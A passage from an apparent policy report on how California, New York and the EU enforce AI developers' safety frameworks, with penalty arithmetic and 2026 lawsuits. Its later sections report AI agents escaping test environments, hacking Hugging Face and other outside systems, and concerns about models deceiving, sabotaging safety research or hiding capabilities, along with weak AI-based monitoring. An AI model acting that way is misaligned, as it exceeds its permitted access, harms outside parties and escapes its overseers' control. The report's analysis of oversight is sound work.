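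The law still gives A a reason to withdraw openly, which helps its rivals because a pledge is easier to sustain when they discover breaches quickly. In the earlier example of repeated dealings, if rivals took a quarter to notice a breach, a company had to give the next quarter at least half the weight of the current one. If they learn of it within a month, the minimum falls to 0.125 (0.5³), which almost any company would meet. But the law speeds up the discovery of a secret breach only if an employee reports it or something goes visibly wrong.

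Even if a company discloses a change to its framework, the disclosure may come too late. In an assurance game, a developer keeps testing if it is confident that its rival will too, so it needs to know that the rival's framework has been weakened before the rival releases a model. Requiring 30 days' notice before a weaker framework takes effect would help more than allowing 30 days to publish it afterward. It would also prevent the rival from gaining a lead by surprise.

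Like the Seoul commitments, SB 53 also lets rivals promise different things, so B's framework need not require any outside testing at all.

### What a violation would cost

The maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is about ten and a half minutes of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year. Keeping a promise can cost much more. If six weeks of testing cost A 1 percent of its revenue for that period, it would lose about $58 million. Even if A were certain to be fined the maximum, it would pay less than 2 percent of that.

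The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, which the act does not specify. If each day counted separately, a year of noncompliance could cost $365 million, or 0.73 percent of the company's annual revenue. If releasing an untested model counted as one violation, the maximum would be $1 million, however many people used the model.

SB 1047 would have capped penalties for the most serious violations at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30 percent for later violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For a model with a computing bill of $1 billion, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million. A $100 million penalty would have outweighed A's $58 million if the chance of paying it was above 58 percent.

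A finding against a company could also harm it beyond the fine. Steptoe, a law firm, warns its clients about losing public goodwill. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact, so a person injured by a model could sue under ordinary liability law and use the finding as evidence of carelessness. Investors might claim that the company had misled them. A bank or government department might hesitate to buy from a supplier that a court had found in breach of its own safety rules, especially if a competitor sold something similar.

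For a large developer these costs could easily exceed $1 million, perhaps through a single lost contract. But they are an unreliable deterrent, because the attorney general has to learn of the breach, decide to sue and win. A settlement in which the company admits nothing would give other plaintiffs less evidence to use. Customers can only punish a careless developer by moving to a more careful one, which is difficult if every leading company has a similar record. A company can also avoid a finding altogether by amending its framework before doing something the old version ruled out.

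### Whether enforcement makes promises vaguer

The more precise a promise is, the easier it is to prove that a company broke it. If a framework contains 40 checkable promises and the company has a 5 percent chance of breaking each one in a given year, the chance of at least one violation that year is 87 percent (1 − 0.95^40). If Anthropic had filed its original testing schedule under SB 53, it could have faced a penalty for finishing one round of testing three days late, whereas a promise to test "regularly" would have carried almost no such risk.

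Braithwaite predicted this evasion, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the fine is trivial. The company in the example would expect two violations a year and pay at most $2 million, hardly enough to make it rewrite its policy. Vagueness makes more sense if companies fear the lawsuits and publicity that might follow a finding of a violation, but then the law also deters violations more than the fine alone would.

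Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). On 19 December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, AI sabotage, and loss of control over AI models. Anthropic said at the time that the law would keep companies' commitments to transparency from being "abandoned quietly". About two months later it dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary RSP and published a long explanation.

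Keeping its voluntary policy separate from the framework the law requires lets a company try ambitious promises without risking a fine whenever one fails. The law still applies to the voluntary policy in part, because a materially false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk is a violation wherever it appears. Anthropic could face a penalty for claiming to have taken a precaution it had skipped, but not merely for openly abandoning a precaution in the RSP.

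Anthropic's enforceable compliance framework has tended to follow its voluntary RSP. The company had revised the framework three times by 24 July 2026. The first revision came six days after the new RSP in February and changed the risk tiers in every category. The third brought the framework into line with the RSP's new threshold for automated research, 16 days after that threshold took effect.

OpenAI also keeps its legal document separate from its Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) announced the legal document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the European Union. It firmly commits OpenAI to having models evaluated before release and to withholding any whose remaining risk is above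 acceptable levels unless further safeguards bring it down. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and whether a model has reached a threshold is partly "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The document states only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" input from outside experts. An attorney general would struggle to prove a breach of either of these last two provisions.

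Some of this caution is scientifically reasonable. No single test can establish that a model is safe, and a company bound to a bad numerical threshold may make worse decisions than one that weighs all the evidence. But neither point is a reason to make the use of outside experts optional.

The broadest comparison of framework wording over time comes from Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study at the Oxford Internet Institute. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks that could still be found, and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of the companies. Several of the changes made promises harder to check:

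| Company and date of new text | Earlier wording | Later wording | The company's account of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A research threshold at progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, with double the rate as an example | Progress substantially faster than "historical rates" | Described its threshold definitions as "sharpened" |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" |
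| Anthropic, February 2026 | Plan security audits, which it expected to include independent checks of its threat models and tests by renowned experts | Security controls "regularly tested and independently reviewed", in the compliance framework | No mention of the move |
| xAI, June 2026 | Deploy only if the model lies less than half the time on the MASK test | Judge whether each risk is acceptable, with a margin of security | None found |

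Microsoft's change is the clearest sign of a legal minimum lowering a voluntary standard, since SB 53 requires a review only once a year. Anthropic's commitment to security audits became less specific when it became legally enforceable. xAI dropped one of the few numbers in any of these documents from the framework it filed. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had recorded two for xAI, the limit on lying and a rule that models answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry.

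SB 53 is unlikely to be the only reason companies' frameworks are imprecise. Google DeepMind removed its numerical example a week before Newsom signed the law. Before the law took effect, Stelling and colleagues found subjective terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" in many frameworks, and all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Companies had other reasons to avoid precision, including competition and uncertainty about how to measure danger.

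Zhu's totals also do not show that promises began to weaken faster. Overall, 75 percent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. The share was 78 percent in revisions before 2026 and 72 percent from 2026 onward. Google DeepMind's revision in April 2026 strengthened more commitments than it weakened, and Meta's added 57 new ones. But these figures come mainly from companies' principal policies, and they omit revisions to Anthropic's compliance framework because the company had taken down the earlier versions. They cannot show whether OpenAI or Anthropic would have made firmer legal promises if no penalty had applied.

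### Disclosure as a first step

Supporters of SB 53 can point out that it covers every large frontier developer, including those that never signed a pledge. The legislature found that some companies did not report enough for the public to judge their safety practices, and the act now makes all large frontier developers report on the same subjects. It also gives safety staff a way to report a broken promise. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it said that it would prefer federal rules but that AI would keep advancing without agreement in Washington.

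The information could also help lawmakers write a stronger law later. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Another state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers.

Critics object that California has made companies describe their safety measures without making the companies safer. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls the law a good first step but a poor basis for national rules. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general must rely on news reports, tips and suspicion. It adds that the act does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic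 risk it identifies in a model already on the market. The working group whose recommendations led to the bill had itself concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient", and cited the tobacco industry's record of distorting what the public knew.

SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risk, so a statement that a company does essentially nothing about these risks would probably not qualify. ARI's claim that a company could publish such a statement is therefore slightly overstated. But a framework with very modest safeguards probably would qualify, and ARI is right that a company can discard a commitment by publishing an updated policy.

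Unless a stronger law follows, SB 53 mainly gives the public a record of what companies promise and when they change those promises. By June 2026, Anthropic was proposing a federal regime that would go well beyond disclosure and include testing models for catastrophic risks and licensing the evaluators.

That record is also hard to follow. Zhu found that where companies published some account of a revision, they did not clearly identify 64 percent of the changes and did not mention 30 percent even in general terms. They were also less likely to identify a weakened commitment than a strengthened one. The share of changes not clearly identified was 60 percent in the three such revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show much about the law's effect, and the figures are also uncertain because language models did much of the coding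 and no second person checked it independently.

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of one Anthropic revision showed all five material changes, but two of them were not clear from the company's written summaries. Producing such a list would take a developer little work, and its rivals would know which safeguards it had dropped.

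## How New York and the European Union enforce similar duties

New York has copied most of SB 53 into its own law and added an office to administer it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce severe risks whether or not they promised to, and following a voluntary code is one way to show that they have. A company that openly weakens its own framework can still comply with New York's law but might violate the EU's.

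### New York's version of SB 53

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. She objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

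The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the entire earlier text. They removed the 2025 version's ban on large developers releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, from earlier figures that JD Supra gives as $10 million and $30 million.

New York's legislature found that voluntary safety frameworks were an established best practice among the major developers, but that some companies still disclosed too little. It therefore made the frameworks compulsory for companies above the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's, if their models are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the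 RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so a company could publish one document for both. If it then broke a promise in that document, each state could seek a penalty, with a combined maximum of $2 million for a first violation and $4 million for a later one.

New York also kept the main weakness of SB 53, which is that a company can weaken its framework without approval and publish the change up to 30 days later. Developer A in the earlier example could drop its six weeks of outside testing as easily in New York as in California. If A broke the promise instead and saved $58 million, New York's attorney general would have to prove 20 violations to recover that much, even at the maximum penalties of $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

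### Registration, fees and faster reports

New York requires registration as well as disclosure. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the developer's contacts and, if the developer is privately held, everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

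This resembles a license, but the act does not require the office to judge whether a model is safe before the company registers. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to register, an amount that a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in within a second. The fees may matter more than the fine, because they pay for supervision without yearly negotiations over the state budget. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers split that equally, each would pay $2 million a year, twice the maximum fine for a first violation.

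New York's office should also learn of accidents sooner than its Californian counterpart. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so, while California allows 15 days. Companies also need the office's agreement to send their summaries of risks from internal use less often than every three months, whereas California lets them choose any reasonable schedule.

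However, New York may be less likely than California to find out that a company skipped a test. SB 53 protects safety staff who report violations, but New York's act does not, so an employee who reported a skipped test would have to rely on other laws for protection against dismissal. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the office, but the act defines these narrowly, and a skipped test does not qualify.

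The office can write rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting and publication requirements. It might use this power to make companies announce a weaker framework before they release a model under it. Rivals would then get advance warning, which SB 53 does not give them. A company could object that the act itself allows 30 days after the change to announce it. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Hochul has also said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch". A power over reporting and publication probably does not cover such safeguards, so the governor would likely need another statute.

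The state is still hiring for this work. Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire in September 2026, and the office opened registration on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to pursue violations and named its leader while recruiting the rest of the staff, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

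### The European duty and the voluntary Code

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The heavier duties cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York, and the European rules apply regardless of a developer's revenue.

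Article 55 of the act, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires the developer of such a model to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of developing, releasing or using it. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The two American states require a company to mitigate risks only as the company's own framework provides.

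The European duty is stricter but vaguer. Article 55 does not specify which safeguards are good enough or how much risk may remain. Until a formal European standard exists, companies may show that they comply with the article by relying on a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission's AI Office published on 10 July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes. Under Article 56, which SpringLex reproduces, the AI Office and a board of member states' representatives must assess whether the Code covers what the act requires.

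Most of the leading developers signed in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the act, because the AI Office expects it to meet the same obligations another way, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

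Fining only companies that sign a pledge can discourage them from signing. The European Union avoids this problem because the duty applies whether or not a company signs the Code, and signing offers a more predictable way to show compliance. But the AI Office has to hold non-signatories to an equally high standard. If it accepted weaker evidence from Meta than the Code requires from Google, companies would again have a reason not to sign.

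### From a request for documents to a recall

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, did not change that date. The package postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

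The Commission can start by demanding documents and other information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, its request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* page says that the Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the source code. Unlike the two American acts, these rules therefore allow a serious inspection before anyone has proved that a company broke a promise.

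If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the European Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk. Under the Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses. Companies do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission has to notice the danger and act in time. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can evaluate models before release, which would help if officials knew a dangerous model was coming.

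Article 93 also provides the most direct way in any of the three laws to turn a pledge into a legal duty. During talks with the Commission, a developer can offer commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding by decision. If five developers each offered six weeks of outside testing, the Commission could bind all five, and the result would be close to an enforceable mutual pledge, at least for Europe. No company's commitment would depend on another's, though the Commission could try to negotiate similar terms with each.

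When the Commission makes a commitment binding, it may also declare that it has no further grounds for action, so a company might offer modest safeguards to end an investigation that could have led to stricter ones. The fining rules cover refusal of a measure that the Commission requested, but do not mention breach of a commitment that the company offered. To fine such a breach, the Commission might have to show that the company had also infringed one of the act's underlying duties.

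### What a European fine could deter

The European Union can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. New York's maximum for a single repeat violation equals about half an hour of the same company's revenue.

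In the two-developer example, the expected penalty had to exceed 2 points. If each point is worth $100 million, a European fine of $1.5 billion equals 15 points, which is enough to deter a company that sees more than a 13.3 percent chance (2/15) of paying it. New York's $3 million fine equals 0.03 points, which would be too little even if every violation led to a fine. The European fine is still far below the 197 points needed to deter a company that expected a lasting lead. The EU's power to restrict or withdraw a model could still reduce that company's gain, but only by keeping the model out of the European market.

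The fixed sum is higher than 3 percent of turnover for any company with turnover below €500 million, so a newcomer with turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30 percent of that. California and New York do not require such a newcomer to have a framework, so they set no penalty for breaking one.

The Commission can impose these fines only for intentional or negligent conduct, so a careful company that makes an honest mistake has a defense. SB 53 does not give that defense to a company that fails to follow its framework. The Commission must also send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets the amount, but Article 101 does not specify how. Officials could reasonably reduce a fine for a company that had kept most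 of its commitments, or treat a broken commitment as evidence that the company knew what it should have done.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed them that week in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the recipients. On 1 September, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies had received requests, and Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* put the number at more than 30.

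Some of the AI Office's questions to the 30 companies concerned copyright rather than catastrophic dangers. Mätzler writes that only developers of models with systemic risk received the additional questions about Article 55.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to a Euronews article summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Their AI agents had hacked outside organizations over the summer. The companies had volunteered some documents about the incidents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Virkkunen said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Under a voluntary pledge, a company can decide for itself when it has disclosed enough, but it now risks a fine if its answers to these requests are incomplete.

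Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development as well as its release, which favors the Commission. But the duties apply to companies that place models on the European market, and a company could argue that a model still in testing is not yet on that market. The answer matters beyond these two cases because a pledge is hardest to sustain when developers can gain a lead from models they use only internally.

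Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly raised its strongest power, saying that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The threat could influence companies even if the Commission never carries it out, much as the nuclear regulator's power to close plants strengthened the industry's own inspections.

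### Whether a careless rival is an excuse

Suppose developer A has told the AI Office about its six-week test but wants to skip the test because developer B has released a comparable model with weaker filters. In California or New York, A could amend its framework, or use an exception for rivals' conduct if the framework already has one. Neither state's act contains such an exception or forbids a company from adopting one.

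In Europe, amending the framework would not be enough, because Article 55 has no exception for a rival's conduct. The Code cannot add one that overrides the act, because it is only a means of demonstrating compliance with the duty. A would have to show that it was still mitigating the systemic risk from its own model without the six-week test, and its evidence would have to withstand a request for documents and possibly an evaluation.

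A's best argument would be that B has already made the dangerous capability available, so A's release adds little risk. OpenAI and Anthropic use similar reasoning in their voluntary policies. The argument has some basis because Article 55 does not specify whether a company should measure the whole risk from its model or only the risk it adds to what others have created. The Commission must also respect proportionality when it sets a fine, so B's conduct might reduce A's penalty even if it did not excuse the breach.

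The important difference is that A does not have the final say, because the AI Office can examine both models and take action against B, which has the same duty. If the office accepted A's excuse and did nothing about B, the next company could cite both A and B. If it made B strengthen its filters, A would lose its reason for skipping the test.

The table compares the three regimes for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion.

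| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the content | The company, on subjects the act lists | The company, on the same subjects | The legislature sets general duties; a voluntary Code or the company's own evidence fills in the detail |
| Who checks | The attorney general, relying heavily on reports by employees | A state office receives reports; the attorney general pursues violations | The AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models |
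| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1.5 billion (3 percent of worldwide turnover) |
| Whether release can be blocked | The act gives no such power | The company must register and pay its share first, but the act requires no safety approval | The Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing; no prior approval |
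| Whether a rival's conduct is an excuse | Only if the company's own framework makes it one | Only if the company's own framework makes it one | Article 55 has no exception; the company can argue that its model adds little risk, and the Commission decides, subject to the courts |

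## The first attempts to enforce safety promises

Before a government can collect any of these penalties, someone has to notice that a developer has broken a promise and show which one. An attorney general or another plaintiff then has to prove the breach and win a remedy before the company has finished profiting from it. A case can fail at any of these four steps, so the chance that a company pays is the product of the four chances. If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, the company pays for 41 percent of its breaches (0.8^4), and if each succeeds half the time, it pays for 6 percent.

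In the two-developer example, the expected penalty had to exceed $200 million. The fine would therefore have to exceed $488 million at the higher success rate and $3.2 billion at the lower one.

There were three attempts to enforce safety promises in California in 2026. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and in November four nonprofits went to court, followed by the state. By early December no court was known to have ruled on any of these accusations.

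### A dispute over what OpenAI had promised

SB 53 had been in force for five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, according to the company's safety report, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rules out releasing a model with that rating before safeguards are in place, as Fortune (2026) reported the same day. The safeguards OpenAI listed were safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced capabilities and threat intelligence.

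Those measures mainly target people who might misuse the model. The Midas Project alleged that the framework also called for safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceived its users, sabotaged safety research or hid what it could do. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February that, according to the group, OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If the group was right, OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework, which SB 53 forbids.

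OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the text. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the system card had clarified it. In OpenAI's reading, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work for long periods without supervision. The system card describes GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on long-running tasks that involve research, tools and complex execution. That description gives outsiders a reason to ask how the company decided whether the model had long-range autonomy, though it does not prove that the model had it in OpenAI's sense.

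The Midas Project spotted the possible breach within five days because OpenAI had published both the framework and the rating. It was harder to establish what OpenAI had promised. A court would have little precedent for choosing between the two readings. Judges often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it, but they are also reluctant to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule. Either approach could apply to a framework under SB 53.

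It is also unclear whether OpenAI had clarified its promise or changed it. A material change would have required it to publish a new framework, with a justification, by 7 March. Either way, rivals learned how OpenAI interpreted the promise only after it had released the model.

Much of the evidence against OpenAI came from its own cautious rating. The company treated the model as High without definitive evidence that it reached that threshold. If OpenAI had waited for proof, the Midas Project would have had no published rating to cite. When enforcement depends on a company's own ratings, a cautious rating can therefore be legally riskier than an optimistic one, which adds to the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

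California's attorney general does not appear to have responded publicly to the allegation, and no penalty had become public by early December, ten months after the release. His office may be investigating in private. A similar complaint would be harder to bring now, because OpenAI has since written its separate legal framework, which leaves more to the company's judgment.

### California's suit over escaped agents

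The state's first major case against OpenAI concerns an accident during testing. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court over an attack in July. Experimental OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had reached the public internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI:

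- leaves out or removes the safeguards of its public models while it trains and experiments with new ones;
- assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight;
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped the test environment;
- broke its own internal policies and pressed on despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

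Some of the underlying facts have better support than the accusations. METR investigated the attack in August and found that about 700 agents had joined it. OpenAI says it did not learn of the attack until days later, when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI misled anyone or knowingly endangered the public.

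OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). He added that the company took misalignment seriously and would keep working constructively with the attorney general. Attorney General Bonta, however, alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

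Pusateri has a point about the rest of the industry. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. These cases don't excuse OpenAI, but they matter for mutual restraint. An order that made only OpenAI's testing slower and safer would raise OpenAI's costs but not its rivals', unless the rivals changed their own practices for fear of a similar order.

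### Older law in place of SB 53

The title of California's complaint names two laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. Bonta does not invoke SB 53 in the title or his introduction. It could still support the case, because a practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates another statute.

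SB 53 fits this case rather badly. It treats a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured, and Bonta's introduction describes no injuries. To show that OpenAI broke its framework, he would also need to find a clear enough promise in it about test environments.

The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise, so a developer that never signed a pledge is just as exposed to such a claim. The claim about misleading the public is closer to enforcing a pledge because it depends on what OpenAI told people about its safeguards.

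Bonta is asking for civil penalties and for court orders to stop the danger. In cases that public officials bring, the Unfair Competition Law has long allowed penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, compared with SB 53's $1 million. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. If it counted each of a million misled customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. OpenAI could therefore face far heavier penalties under the older law than under SB 53, or hardly any, and developers cannot know which to expect when they decide how much to spend on containment.

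Other states have turned to the courts. Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that they had put speed to market ahead of safety and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued on 14 October, with many claims similar to earlier ones against Meta. Consumer law is well suited to Florida's case, which is about harm to a product's users. It is less clear how well that law will handle an unreleased model.

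Because general laws already existed, Bonta did not have to wait for a legislature to foresee that AI agents might break out of a test. But judges would have to decide what careful testing requires after the event, one company at a time, and that can be very slow. In California's best-known nuisance case against an industry, local governments sued makers of lead paint in 2000 and did not settle until 2019, for $305 million. Bonta's office filed its complaint about four months after the attack, which is quick for a lawsuit, but the filing did not by itself require OpenAI to change anything.

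### The nonprofits' request for an order to stop

On 12 November 2026, four days before the state sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in the same court. The four nonprofits want a judge to bar the five developers from developing or deploying new AI models, Swenson (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

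In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits mainly argue that the companies know their systems are dangerous and have no reliable way to control them, not that they broke a pledge. The nonprofits point to recent hacking incidents and rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. They cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

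The companies' own warnings make it easier to show that they knew of the danger, but the nonprofits still have to show that building the systems is illegal. An executive who sincerely believes a technology is dangerous does not necessarily break the law by developing it. If the nonprofits' argument succeeded, companies would have a reason to stop giving such warnings, which would leave the public and lawmakers less informed.

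The Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general and some local prosecutors sue on the public's behalf, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. That requirement is hard to meet for a nonprofit that neither competes with the developers nor bought a faulty product from them. In 2023, however, California's supreme court allowed the California Medical Association to proceed with its suit against the insurer Aetna. The court held that an organization can qualify if it spent resources countering a practice that threatened its mission, provided it did not spend them on the lawsuit. The four nonprofits will probably need a similar argument.

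The same rule might give companies in a mutual pledge a legal claim that SB 53 does not. If a developer lost sales to a rival that lied about its safety tests, it could claim to have lost money. But suing could allow the rival's lawyers to examine the developer's own tests, which may be one reason no developer is known to have tried.

Private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties or ordinary damages under this law. They can ask for a court order and the return of money the defendant took from them. The nonprofits are asking only for an order. If a company expects a large enough gain, no fine it could afford will deter it, because it can pay and carry on. But if it disobeys an order, it is in contempt of court, and the judge can keep raising the sanctions until it complies, or even jail the people responsible.

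A judge can also issue a preliminary order before trial if the plaintiffs seem likely to win and waiting would do more harm than the order would. Such an order is one of the few remedies that could arrive before a developer had secured its lead. If it covered all five companies, it would do what a mutual pledge is meant to do, since none would fall behind the other four by obeying, but developers outside the suit could carry on.

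An order to halt AI development is a lot to expect from one judge applying a general statute on business practices. The judge would have to define which models the companies may not build, and someone would then have to check for secret training runs. A judge can match a fine to the size of the offense, but an order to halt development has enormous consequences, so a judge with doubts is likely to refuse it or narrow it severely.

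### What an outside reviewer could confirm

In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the attack. A skipped safety test has no victim until the model harms someone, so evidence of it usually has to come from inside the company.

Even the company may not have that evidence readily available. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work for unauthorized access to outside systems, and on 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It reported finding no other case as serious.

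A security breach went unnoticed for about seven months at a company that was looking for such cases, and it came to light because an outsider was about to see the records. The wider search still relied on Anthropic's own model. This is apparently common. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies depend mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on instructions in the prompt.

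METR's reviews of Anthropic give a better idea of what outsiders can establish. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal version of its August report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence it presented, but not whether that evidence was complete, because they could not go through its systems.

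Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July. They based this more on the models' limited abilities than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. These findings don't establish whether Anthropic kept its promises.

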